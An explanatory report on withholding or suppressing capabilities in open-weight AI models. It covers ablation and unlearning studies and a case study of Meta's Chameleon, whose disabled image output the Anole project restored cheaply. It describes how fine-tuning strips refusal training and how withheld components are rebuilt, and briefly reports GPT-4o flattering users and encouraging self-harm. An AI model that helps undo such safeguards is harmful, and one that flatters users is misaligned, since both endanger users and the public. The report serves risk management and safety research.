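# Withholding weights or suppressing capabilities in open-weight AI releases

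## Three ways an open-weight model can lack a capability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they encode what the model has learned. Publishing them lets outside researchers study the model directly, speakers of small languages adapt it, and hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company. But it also lets people adapt the model to do harm. A developer may therefore want to publish a model while withholding one dangerous capability, such as copying a particular person's voice or giving expert help with a pathogen.

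A developer can prevent an open-weight model from showing a capability by removing the material it would have learned it from when choosing the training data, by leaving out the parameters the capability needs, or by publishing those parameters and training the model not to use them. A user may see the model fail to do what they ask in all three cases, but the methods differ in how much work it takes to restore the capability.

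The problem now extends to strong models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### What a download contains

Many developers publish through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) lists what a typical release there includes. The weight files take up nearly all the space and are often split into numbered pieces. A configuration file records the settings that a program needs to build the model. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, these include the number of layers and the "hidden size", roughly the width of each layer. Tokenizer files hold the rules for cutting text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes as numbers. Hugging Face's *Glossary* gives the example of "VRAM", which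 one older tokenizer splits into "V", "RA" and "M". Some downloads also include their own code.

A weight file contains named tables of numbers, and running the model requires a program, called the inference code, that specifies how to use each table. For common designs, this code already exists in public software. In 2026, when the AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model of about one trillion parameters, four public programs could run it on the first day, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. A developer who leaves out only the inference code doesn't withhold much, because a competent programmer can usually rewrite it from the published design.

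Most releases leave out the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source". They also leave out most of what surrounds a model in a commercial product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A developer can publish a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs, alongside the weights, but whoever downloads both decides whether to turn the guard model on.

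### The parts of a model and the stages of its training

The largest part of a model is usually the backbone, the shared network that does most of the computation and holds most of the knowledge. It takes in tokens and produces hidden states, lists of numbers that each represent a token in its context. A small model in Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* produces 768 numbers per token. An output head, typically one or a few layers, turns the hidden states into a usable output, such as a score for each possible next token.

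Models that handle pictures or sound often also need an encoder, which turns an image or a recording into the model's internal codes, or a decoder, which turns codes back into an image or a sound. (The term "decoder model" can also mean any network that writes text by predicting the next word.) In a modular multimodal model, the developer attaches separately trained encoders or decoders to a language model. In an early-fusion model, such as Meta's Chameleon, one backbone learns text and images together from the start. The design affects separability, the degree to which a capability depends on parameters that someone can remove without breaking the rest of the model.

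During pretraining, a model learns broad knowledge from a very large amount of text, images or sound. The result is a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and usually includes refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on additional data, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it.

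Pretraining costs far more than post-training. Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training needs only moderate computation, but a good deal of labour. Someone who downloads the model gets the results of pretraining for free and pays only for the changes they want to make.

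### Absent, suppressed, never learned

Parameters are absent when the developer trains a complete system but releases only part of it. The missing part is a withheld component. Such a release is like a camera body sold without a lens. No setting on the camera will produce a proper photograph, but the owner can fit any lens made for that mount. Developers have released several speech models without the encoder that turns a recording of a person into codes for that person's voice.

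A suppressed capability is still present in the released weights, but training has stopped the model from showing it. Refusal training is the most common form of suppression. Thinking Machines accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that users can remove refusals, so it does not count them as a durable safeguard for Inkling. Unlearning goes further and tries to remove particular knowledge from an already trained model through more training. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that current unlearning methods obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. It seems safer to class unlearning as suppression unless tests on a given model show otherwise.

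A model can also lack a capability because the developer filtered the training data and the model never learned it. Tse and colleagues write that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. The user can still teach the model that capability, or supply the missing facts in a prompt. Related knowledge can help the model learn it much faster, just as a Spanish speaker would learn Portuguese much faster than someone who knows no related language.

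Filtering probably works better for some subjects than others. Thinking Machines suggests that a meaningful share of biological knowledge depends on specific findings about protocols, reagents and conditions, which a model learns from particular documents rather than by general reasoning. If so, removing those documents from the training data removes the knowledge, though the company admits that a capable enough model might re-derive it.

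### Recovery cost

These cases can all be measured by how much data, computation and skill someone would need to regain the missing capability from what the developer released.

Restoring a capability that depends on a withheld component requires obtaining or training a replacement. Obtaining one may take almost no effort if another laboratory publishes a compatible part or the original leaks. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they thought security at AI companies might not hold against sophisticated attackers. If no replacement is available, the difficulty of training one depends on how much the missing part did and how easily an outsider can infer the codes it exchanged with the backbone.

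Recovering a suppressed capability means reversing some training. This tends to take little compute because the model has already learned the underlying knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make suppression resist tampering and found that fine-tuning could consistently undo them within several hundred steps (updates of the weights).

For knowledge the model never learned, the cost is that of teaching it, and here there is a careful measurement. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on ordinary games but gave them no training signal for moves made in reply to check, which arise on about 7% of boards. Later they restored the signal and counted how many tokens of training each model needed to reach a fixed level of skill. They expressed the result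 as a ratio:

relative cost = tokens needed after the signal returns ÷ tokens needed by a new model of the same size

From the most advanced checkpoint of each run, the models needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model needed. Counting a short warm-up that contained none of the restored data raises the figure to 3.1–7.5%. Marosi and Antal also taught the same checkpoints an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, with the move labels scrambled, which took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens. So most of the saving seems to come from what the models had already learned about chess.

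The cost of teaching a model the skill also fell fairly steadily as models improved. Marosi and Antal compare each model with a second one that has made the same general progress but had the full training signal throughout. They measure how far the second model exceeds the target level of skill in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Once there was such a surplus, each further logit cut the relative cost about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in strings that describe molecules. This trend is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on filtering as models advance.

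There are limits to how far this generalizes, because the skills were harmless, the largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the experimenters had exactly the right data. Somebody looking for hazardous knowledge may not have such data, which is one reason to consider data as well as computation when estimating how hard that knowledge is to obtain.

How resistant a model appears also depends on the unit of measurement. O'Brien and colleagues report that models pretrained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, far more than suppression had withstood, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that filtering gave any advantage here, and proves that the absence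 of information at release cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. A developer has to measure how much effort recovery takes with the easiest method an adversary could find.

Skill is the hardest component of recovery effort to quantify. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might modify a model into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Even when recovery takes great effort, a professional team that restores a capability can publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. The effort therefore falls mainly on whoever restores the capability first.

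### Why the difference matters more once the weights are public

A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, and a corrected version would help only those who chose to install it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this would stop many casual users, but a determined person can find the files elsewhere or may already have them.

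The host of a closed model can also watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. If refusal training fails, these other safeguards may catch the failure or at least reveal it. Once a model is downloaded, refusal training may be the only safeguard left, and the developer may never learn that it failed. Thinking Machines offers an intermediate arrangement, a service that lets customers fine-tune a model without receiving the weights, so the company can still monitor use and revoke access.

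Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. This is the main reason to compare safeguards by how hard it is to recover the capability rather than by whether they work on the day of release. A safeguard in published weights has to hold for as long as copies exist, including against methods and compatible parts that other people publish later.

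Withholding also lets the developer change its decision later, which suppression does not. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Similarly, a developer can publish a withheld component later if the risk turns out to be small, but cannot take back a suppressed capability that proves easy to restore.

### Between absent and suppressed

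Some releases fall between the extremes of an absent capability and a suppressed one. A speech model released without its voice encoder lacks some parameters, but its backbone may still be able to speak in any voice for which it receives the right codes. In that case, the download contains most of the capability and lacks only the means of producing those codes. Tse and colleagues describe newer research that separates selected capabilities into modules during pretraining, so that the developer can withhold those modules at release. This would keep more of the capability itself out of the download, though researchers have shown it only at small scale.

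A model can also have part of a capability that its training left out. Marosi and Antal trained another set of chess models entirely on games in which no check ever occurs. When these models met their first check, they ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. They were much worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones. On matched pairs of positions, the largest of them got both right 78% of the time, compared with 93–97% for the fully trained models.

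A release's position on the scale depends on how much of the capability lies in what the developer left out. Determining this requires finding out which parameters the capability uses, because a list of missing files or filtered documents is not enough.

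## How to find which parts of a model a capability depends on

Before withholding part of a model, a developer has to know whether any part would take the capability with it. The test comes down to three questions:

1. Does the capability pass through a part that the developer can identify?
2. Does everything else still work without that part?
3. Is there a second route to the same capability?

Withholding works best when three conditions hold. The developer can find a part of the model that the capability depends on; otherwise there is nothing to leave out. The rest of the model works without that part; otherwise the release will be of little use. The model also has no second route to the capability; otherwise users may still have it after the part is removed. These conditions are usually matters of degree, so the developer needs to measure each one.

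### Interfaces and knowledge

Some capabilities, such as copying a voice from a recording or producing an image, depend on getting information into or out of the model in a particular form. In many models, these capabilities depend on a dedicated encoder or decoder, which is usually much smaller than the backbone. A developer can find this part by reading the model's design, but the backbone may keep much of the capability after it is removed, especially in an early-fusion model.

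An ordinary model has no part dedicated to one area of knowledge or skill, because pretraining adjusts the same shared weights whether the text is about pesticides or nerve agents. Finding a flaw in software draws on the same ability to read and follow code that a programming assistant needs for everyday work. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes hazardous and general knowledge as deeply entangled, with the same weights holding academic competence and potentially dangerous capability. No configuration file lists which weights hold chemistry knowledge, so a developer has to look for them by experiment.

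### Measuring dependence

The standard experiment is ablation, in which a tester disables a part of the model, usually by setting its parameters to zero, and measures how the loss changes on the target capability and on everything else. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. If a part serves only the target capability, disabling it raises the loss on that capability and leaves the loss on everything else unchanged.

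A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, because the last small improvements in training cost far more computation than the early large ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore convert losses into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the altered model's loss ÷ the ordinary model's full training

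A ratio of 0.6 means that the altered model does about as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through its training. An ideal cut would leave the ratio at 1 or above for everything the developer wants to keep and bring it to 0 for the target. In practice, even a model that never saw the target material scores well above 0. In one experiment with children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines still reached 0.65 on such stories, presumably because it had learned English and storytelling from the others. Disabling the part of another model that held this topic gave 0.61. A tester should therefore compare a cut model with one that never learned the subject.

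The loss can also overstate how much a capability depends on one part of a model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish confined to a reserved part of each layer. This part was one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in the MLP, the network that processes each token separately. Zeroing such a part can make the loss very high merely because the model now gives Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which a simple adjustment to its output scores would correct. Shilov and colleagues made that adjustment before measuring the loss.

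The measured damage to a model's other capabilities also depends on which ones are tested. When Jin and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from three models, scores fell somewhat on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decrease. An average over all subjects would hide most of the damage that a medical student or biologist using the model would encounter.

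A tester can check whether the altered model has another route to the capability by training it briefly on the missing subject and measuring again. If the score quickly recovers, the alteration probably suppressed the capability without removing it. Roland and colleagues train on 512 text sequences for each removed subject, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and acknowledge that this represents an adversary with limited resources.

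### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a speech model has 8.1 billion parameters, with 8 billion in the backbone, 60 million in a voice encoder and 40 million in a decoder. The developer worries about the model's ability to copy voices and its knowledge of chemistry. One test removes the voice encoder. Another zeroes the 400 million backbone parameters that contribute most on chemistry texts.

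| Version | Copying a voice | Chemistry questions | General questions | Speaking in a built-in voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 92% | 80% | 78% | 97% |
| Without the voice encoder | 10% | 80% | 78% | 97% |
| Without the chemistry parameters | 91% | 41% | 62% | 95% |

The copying score is how often listeners pick the right speaker out of ten, so guessing gives 10%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. The last column is the share of words that listeners understand.

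The encoder holds 0.7% of the parameters, and removing it reduces copying to the level of guessing and harms nothing else. There are nearly seven times as many chemistry parameters. Removing them eliminates 39 of the 55 points by which the chemistry score exceeded guessing (71%), but also 16 of the 53 points by which the score on general questions did (30%), a loss few developers would accept.

The developer then looks for other routes to each capability. Supplying the backbone with codes from the withheld encoder brings copying back to 92%, so the backbone still has the rest of the skill. A short round of fine-tuning on chemistry texts raises the chemistry score from 41% back to 72%, which suggests that much of the knowledge remained in other weights.

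### Looking for the place where a fact is stored

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, an early and influential method for locating knowledge in a model. For example, a researcher gives the model a prompt about the Space Needle that should be completed with "Seattle" and records the model's internal states. The researcher then adds random noise to the name, so that the model no longer answers correctly, and restores the recorded states one at a time. If restoring a state brings back "Seattle", that state carries information about the fact.

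Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts mainly to MLPs in the middle layers, and could change a fact the model recalled by editing one of them. Researchers still use the method. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, reproduces the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results barely help predict which layers can be edited successfully. They edited each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at several layers. The average success score was above 96% at every layer tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing helped only slightly more when the goal was to erase a fact.

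Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, which would let an edit in one layer override information held in another. Successful edits are therefore a poor guide to where a fact is stored. A developer may change a few weights, see the fact disappear from the model's answers, and still release the weights that hold it. However, the study used short factual prompts, and a complex skill might behave differently.

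Claims about which parts of a model a capability depends on are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore trained personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then tested whether three leading unlearning methods changed those weights in particular. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the most precise of the three scored 0.515 when removing email addresses from the smaller model. A method given the true location scored 0.915, but the two were almost equally good at stopping the model from giving the addresses.

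With the informed method, the model also leaked fewer addresses after further training, but not fewer phone or licence numbers. Precise targeting therefore seems to help when the target itself is precise. Boglioni and colleagues scattered their target across the network at random, and they caution that dense models, which use all their weights on every token, may not store memories very locally.

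There is now direct evidence that shared structure causes some of the damage when a developer tries to remove knowledge from a model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees, and applied three unlearning methods to each. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models suffered about a quarter of the damage to other knowledge under two of the methods. Under the third, the advantage was only about 1.3-fold, and the error ranges overlapped. The models were small, with 254 million parameters, and the training may have changed more than the degree of sharing. However, the study kept the data and unlearning methods the same across models, which earlier studies had not managed.

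### Do experts specialise by subject?

Mixture-of-experts models look more promising, because their designers have already divided much of the backbone into pieces. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. If only a handful of experts contained the model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, a developer could delete them before release.

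The name "expert" is misleading. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used a language model to describe what hundreds of experts in three models do, and tested the descriptions on new text. Most of the experts performed narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. One continues words with chemical suffixes such as "-amine", which a model has to do whether it is answering a pharmacist or a poisoner.

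Herbst and colleagues also grouped one model's vocabulary into anything from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 fine ones, and measured how strongly each expert's output favoured particular clusters. In the late layers, experts specialised much more strongly in fine clusters than in broad ones. Some experts were exceptions, including one that handles mostly patents and legal documents. But a developer who wants to remove a subject would usually have to remove many experts that also do other work.

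Some experts are also essential to the model's general performance. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) measured perplexity, a transformation of the loss that is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 in all, produced a perplexity of 59.86 on general text, compared with 8.71 after removing three others. An expert can therefore be tiny and easy to identify, yet leaving it out of a release would badly damage the whole model.

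Jin and colleagues were more selective, looking for experts that the model used more often on hazardous text than on general text. But they warn that setting even these experts to zero would severely damage general ability. They used these experts only as starting points for new ones, then trained the model further to move the hazardous knowledge into the new experts.

### Skills that look more local than expected

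Whole experts may be the wrong unit to examine. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks at neurons, the individual hidden units inside experts. It scores each neuron in six models by how much it contributed when the model processed code, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text or chat. The 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of the same kind of text, and by 15–24% between different kinds. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

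They then zeroed the top 10% of neurons for one kind of text at a time. Without the code neurons, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests where they had previously scored 29–98%. Without the mathematics neurons, they scored at most about 1% on grade-school problems. Zeroing 10% of neurons at random never lowered a score by more than 16 points. This is good evidence that some skills depend heavily on an identifiable minority of neurons, and it counts against the claim that knowledge is spread evenly through the backbone.

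The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is much weaker evidence that a developer could leave those neurons out without damaging the model's other abilities. They scored each damaged model only on tests that matched the neurons they had removed, so they did not check whether a model without its code neurons could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a letter. There is reason to doubt that it could, because only 28–40% of the top neurons for one group of texts appeared in no other group's top set, although some of this overlap was between two formats of the same subject.

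A score of zero is also weak evidence that a capability depends on the removed neurons in particular. A program has to be right in every detail to pass a test, so modest damage almost anywhere in the model can make it fail. When Zhou and colleagues removed a random 25% of neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models they tested, its programming scores also fell to almost nothing. Medical capability, which they tested with short answers, was harder to remove. Scores fell by 5 to 38 points in the five models that gave meaningful results.

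The part of a model that a developer finds depends on the text used to find it. Zeroing the neurons that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B used most on Chinese multiple-choice questions cut its score on a Chinese exam from 84% to 37%, but zeroing those it used most on Chinese generation tasks cut the score only to 77%. The multiple-choice neurons may mainly handle the exam's format, or the model may use different neurons for the same knowledge in different settings. In either case, testing in a single format could leave much of the capability in place.

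Jin and colleagues come closer to a full test, because they measured both hazardous knowledge and general ability after removing parts of a model. They first trained a model called Intern-S2 to gather hazardous knowledge in newly added experts. They then tested it on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%. General ability was about equal in the two cases. The new experts clearly held some of the hazardous knowledge, but the model still answered nearly two thirds of the questions correctly without them. Such knowledge is probably even harder to separate in a model that hasn't had this training.

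## How multimodal architecture decides what can be withheld

How much of a capability a developer can withhold by leaving out an encoder or decoder depends on whether the model is modular or early-fusion. Designers choose between the two before training starts, and the choice is hard to reverse by the time someone asks whether image generation is safe to publish.

Reading images and generating them are different capabilities, and a developer may want to release one without the other. A model that describes photographs to blind users needs an image encoder but doesn't need to generate images. Much of the worry about misuse concerns output, such as fake photographs of real people. It therefore helps to know which parameters produce the output and what a release would still contain without them.

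### A language model with an added image encoder

The image and language components of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, from 2024, are about as separable as a multimodal model's can be. According to *Llama Herd Expands*, Meta took a finished Llama 3.1 language model, added an image encoder, and kept the language model's weights fixed during further training. The two models, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, accept images and text but output only text.

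All of that text comes from the language model. Meta never changed that model's weights, so removing the encoder and the layers that connect it leaves exactly Llama 3.1, and a developer would not need to test for damage to other abilities.

An outsider can easily replace a withheld image encoder. *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* (Hu, Ma et al., 2025) describes how an earlier model, LLaVA, takes image features from CLIP, a public encoder, and converts them into the form that a language model expects. Anyone with some training in the field could do the same for Llama 3.1. Withholding the encoder would stop casual users from giving the model images, but only until somebody published a version with another encoder attached. No part of Llama 3.2 Vision produces images, so there is no image generation to withhold.

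### A language model that feeds a speech generator

The Qwen team at Alibaba uses a two-part design in its Omni models. A large network called the thinker takes in text, images and sound and generates a text reply. A smaller network, the talker, receives that text and the thinker's hidden states and predicts a sequence of audio codes, which a decoder turns into speech.

Speech output depends on the talker and the decoder. Without them, the thinker can still process spoken questions and answer them in text. Alibaba has published Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking, which contains only the thinker.

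Leaving out the talker protects very little for speech in general, because a user can pass the text to any text-to-speech program. That program would miss whatever the hidden states convey about tone and emphasis, since it doesn't receive them. But the thinker is public and produces hidden states for any input, so someone could use them to train a new talker. Leaving out the talker would protect more if the talker could do something that public speech programs could not.

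### A shared backbone with separate output parts

Transfusion, a research design that Meta published in 2024, handles more of image generation in weights shared with text. The backbone predicts text one token at a time but makes images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Small image-specific layers convert patches of the noisy image into hidden states and convert the backbone's output back into patches. A separately trained decoder produces the final pixels.

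Only the image output layers and the decoder are used solely to generate images, so a developer could withhold them and still release a model that writes text and reads images. But the backbone did most of the denoising during training, so the released weights would still contain most of what it learned about how images look. In Llama 3.2 Vision, by contrast, the language model's own weights contain nothing learned from images.

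DeepSeek's Janus, another shared-backbone design, has one encoder for reading images and another for generating them, with a separate output head for images. A single language model serves both tasks. Because the encoders are separate, a developer can publish the one for reading without revealing the codes the model uses to generate images.

### One backbone and one vocabulary

In Meta's Chameleon, a single backbone generates text and images by predicting the next token from one vocabulary. Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, does the same for text, images and video. VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model* explains that combining separately trained models works well but limits how far the result can connect information across text and images, or write documents that mix them. These limits give designers a reason to accept a shared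 backbone.

The settings in Hugging Face's *Chameleon* documentation make it possible to follow an image through the smaller of the two models:

1. An encoder turns an image of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 codes, arranged in a 32 × 32 grid. Each code is one of 8,192 entries in a codebook.
2. The codes join the text tokens in a single sequence. The vocabulary has 65,536 entries, and the image codes make up an eighth of it.
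3. The backbone's 32 layers process the sequence and produce a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at each position.
4. The output head scores every entry in the vocabulary, and the program uses the scores to choose the next token.
5. Once the model has written 1,024 image codes, a decoder turns them into pixels.

The encoder, codebook and decoder together form the image tokenizer, a small network separate from the backbone. Each code is one of 8,192 (2^13) possibilities and so takes 13 bits, which brings a whole image to about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes of raw pixels. The decoder therefore has to generate a lot of the fine texture. But the codes already determine whether the picture shows a dog or a valley, and the backbone selects the codes.

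### The half a per cent that belongs only to image output

Within the language model itself, the only parameters that serve image output and nothing else are in the output head. The head has one row of 4,096 weights for each entry in the vocabulary. To score an entry, the program multiplies each weight in the row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds up the products. The rows for image codes therefore contain:

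8,192 × 4,096 = 33,554,432 parameters

Meta (2024) lists the model at 7.04 billion parameters, so these rows account for 0.48% of it, or about one parameter in 210.

Removing them would be a clean cut. Text tokens have their own rows in the head, and Chameleon uses a separate table for reading tokens in, so the model would still write text and understand images. (Some language models use one table for both directions. In such a model, deleting the rows for image codes would also stop it from reading images.)

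The cut does poorly on the other part of the separability test because it leaves a second route to the capability. Each removed row only computes a weighted sum. The harder computation, such as inferring that the next patch should continue the horizon, happens in the 32 layers before it, which the developer has to keep because they also produce text. Somebody who wants to restore image output has to find 34 million new weights, but this should take far less data and computation than training an image generator from scratch, because the hidden states those weights act on already contain most of the necessary information.

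### What Meta released in 2024

On 18 June, Meta (2024) released what it called "key components" of two Chameleon models under a research-only licence. The announcement lists them at 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, though Meta's download page calls the larger one 30B. Both accept any mixture of text and images but output only text. Meta had tuned them for safety but recognised that "risks remain", without naming particular harms, and said it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". It hoped researchers would use the released models to design better ways of detecting and reducing such risks.

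In the acceptable use policy that came with the release, Meta forbids users to circumvent safety measures or "to enable functionality disabled by Meta". Unlike the announcement, the word "disabled" suggests that the capability is still somewhere in the files. Meta would have no need to forbid people to enable a component it had not released.

People who worked with the files disagreed about whether the decoder was among them. Hugging Face's documentation has a note that the image generation module "is not released yet". When the user kowaides asked "Where is the weight of vqmodel's decoder?" on the model's discussion page, someone replied that Meta had not released it and that another lab had trained one.

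The decoder was missing from the converted model because the program that converted Meta's files for use with Hugging Face's software left it out. A proposed change to that program shows that Hugging Face's existing version opened Meta's own image tokenizer file and skipped every table of weights with "decoder" in its name. A programmer had added a comment that the software did not generate images yet.

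The file size also suggests that Meta's download included the image decoder. In the copy that eastwind uploaded as *meta-chameleon-7b*, the image tokenizer takes up 281 megabytes. By the published settings, the encoder and codebook together need about 29 million parameters, or 118 megabytes at four bytes each. The decoder needs another 39 million, which brings the total to about 275 megabytes, close to the actual size.

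Meta's own Chameleon download almost certainly included the decoder, but the converted version did not. The claim that another laboratory trained a decoder is probably a misunderstanding of the Anole project, which trained parameters in the output head and left most of Chameleon unchanged.

Meta did change the output head, or allow it to change. Hu and colleagues plotted its weights and found that the values for image tokens were visibly abnormal, as if noise had been added. Meta may have scrambled these values on purpose, or tuning the model only on text answers might have distorted them. The second explanation has some support, because when Hu and colleagues later trained a working image-generating version on text alone, it lost the ability to make images. Either way, the 2024 release contained everything needed to turn a prompt into a picture except usable values for about 0.5% of the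 parameters.

### What the Anole project recovered

Within weeks, *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) presented a repaired version of the smaller Chameleon model that generates images and mixes them with text. The researchers trained fewer than 40 million parameters, in line with the 34 million calculated above, and used 5,859 images. Training took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips, which AI laboratories commonly used at the time. Those four chip-hours would cost perhaps ten dollars to rent.

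The small number of images is less surprising given that each one supplies 1,024 codes to predict. The 5,859 images therefore give about 6 million examples, or more than 700 for each entry in the codebook. Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, a second project, reports that about 4,600 images were enough to give the original model image output.

Meta's use policy seems to forbid restoring image output. Chern and colleagues nevertheless published Anole's weights under the same licence as Chameleon, along with their code and data. The policy may have discouraged companies worried about lawsuits, but it did not stop a university-style research group from doing the work in public, and others could then use the result without repeating it. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025), for example, builds on Anole to produce a model that generates images as intermediate steps in its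 reasoning.

Anole also lacked the safeguards that Meta might have given an official image generator. Chern and colleagues write that they did not train its image output to be safe, and they ask users to be cautious. Meta had safety-tuned a model that answers in text, and there is little reason to expect that tuning to carry over to images.

### How good the recovered images were

The original evidence of Anole's image quality is limited. Chern and colleagues showed a few dozen examples and judged them by eye. The images match their prompts fairly well, but a selection of good examples doesn't show how often the model fails. Documentation accompanying the proposed Hugging Face change warns that Anole tends to generate "empty" background patches and may return a blank image.

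The follow-up by Hu and colleagues, who include several members of the Anole team, is more informative because it also reports what did not work. Training the same small set of parameters on 30,000 high-quality images brought no noticeable improvement. Adding 100,000 synthetic images produced better faces and waterfalls, but the model still left out things the prompt asked for, such as the guitar a person was supposed to be holding. Repeating the original method on the larger Chameleon model helped more. Its images had richer detail, and it scored about 10% better on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the objects, colours and arrangements a prompt describes.

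One would expect this pattern if the backbone determines the quality and the output rows only pass it on. Hu and colleagues tested the idea by training the output head on just four photographs, all of human faces. The resulting model could also draw camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys.

Four images contain at most 4,096 codes, so at least half of the codebook never appeared as a correct answer during this training. The four images were all faces, so the model must have learned what a camel looks like during Meta's original training, and the released backbone still contained that knowledge.

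Recovery might have taken somewhat more training than Anole suggests if the rows had been left out entirely. If the abnormal rows were the original ones with added noise, some of the original information may have survived, leaving less for the training to restore. Leaving the rows out probably would not have prevented recovery, though, because 700 examples per code is a reasonable amount of data for learning a weighted sum, even from random starting values.

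Restoring the quality of Meta's own model took more work. When Hu and colleagues trained all the parameters with the original Anole settings, the model produced only stripes. Later attempts at training all the parameters sometimes produced chaotic images even though the training loss was very low. After they changed the training objective, their 7-billion-parameter model scored just over 0.39 on GenEval, where 1 is perfect, which they describe as comparable to the Chameleon model that Meta never released.

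The effort needed to recover a withheld capability therefore depends on how much of it an adversary needs. Restoring recognisable pictures took a few chip-hours. Matching the original took a research team several rounds of experiments, though still far less than pretraining requires. Both results date from a time when image generators of this kind were weak. A model with a better backbone would presumably produce better pictures after the same small repair, as the comparison between the two Chameleon sizes suggests.

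### What withholding the decoder would have achieved

Even in an early-fusion model, the decoder that turns image codes into pixels is separate from the backbone. Meta could have left this decoder out of its download without affecting anything the release was meant to do. The table compares this option with the other possible cuts to the smaller Chameleon model, using parameter counts derived from the published settings.

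| Part left out | Parameters | Size relative to the 7.04-billion model | Uses lost | What would help an outsider rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rows for image codes | 34 million | 0.5% | Making images | The backbone's hidden states |
| Decoder | 39 million | 0.6% | Making images | The encoder, which shows what each code looks like |
| Output rows and decoder | 73 million | 1.0% | Making images | Both of the above |
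| Encoder, codebook and decoder | 69 million | 1.0% | Making and reading images | Only the backbone's own use of the codes |

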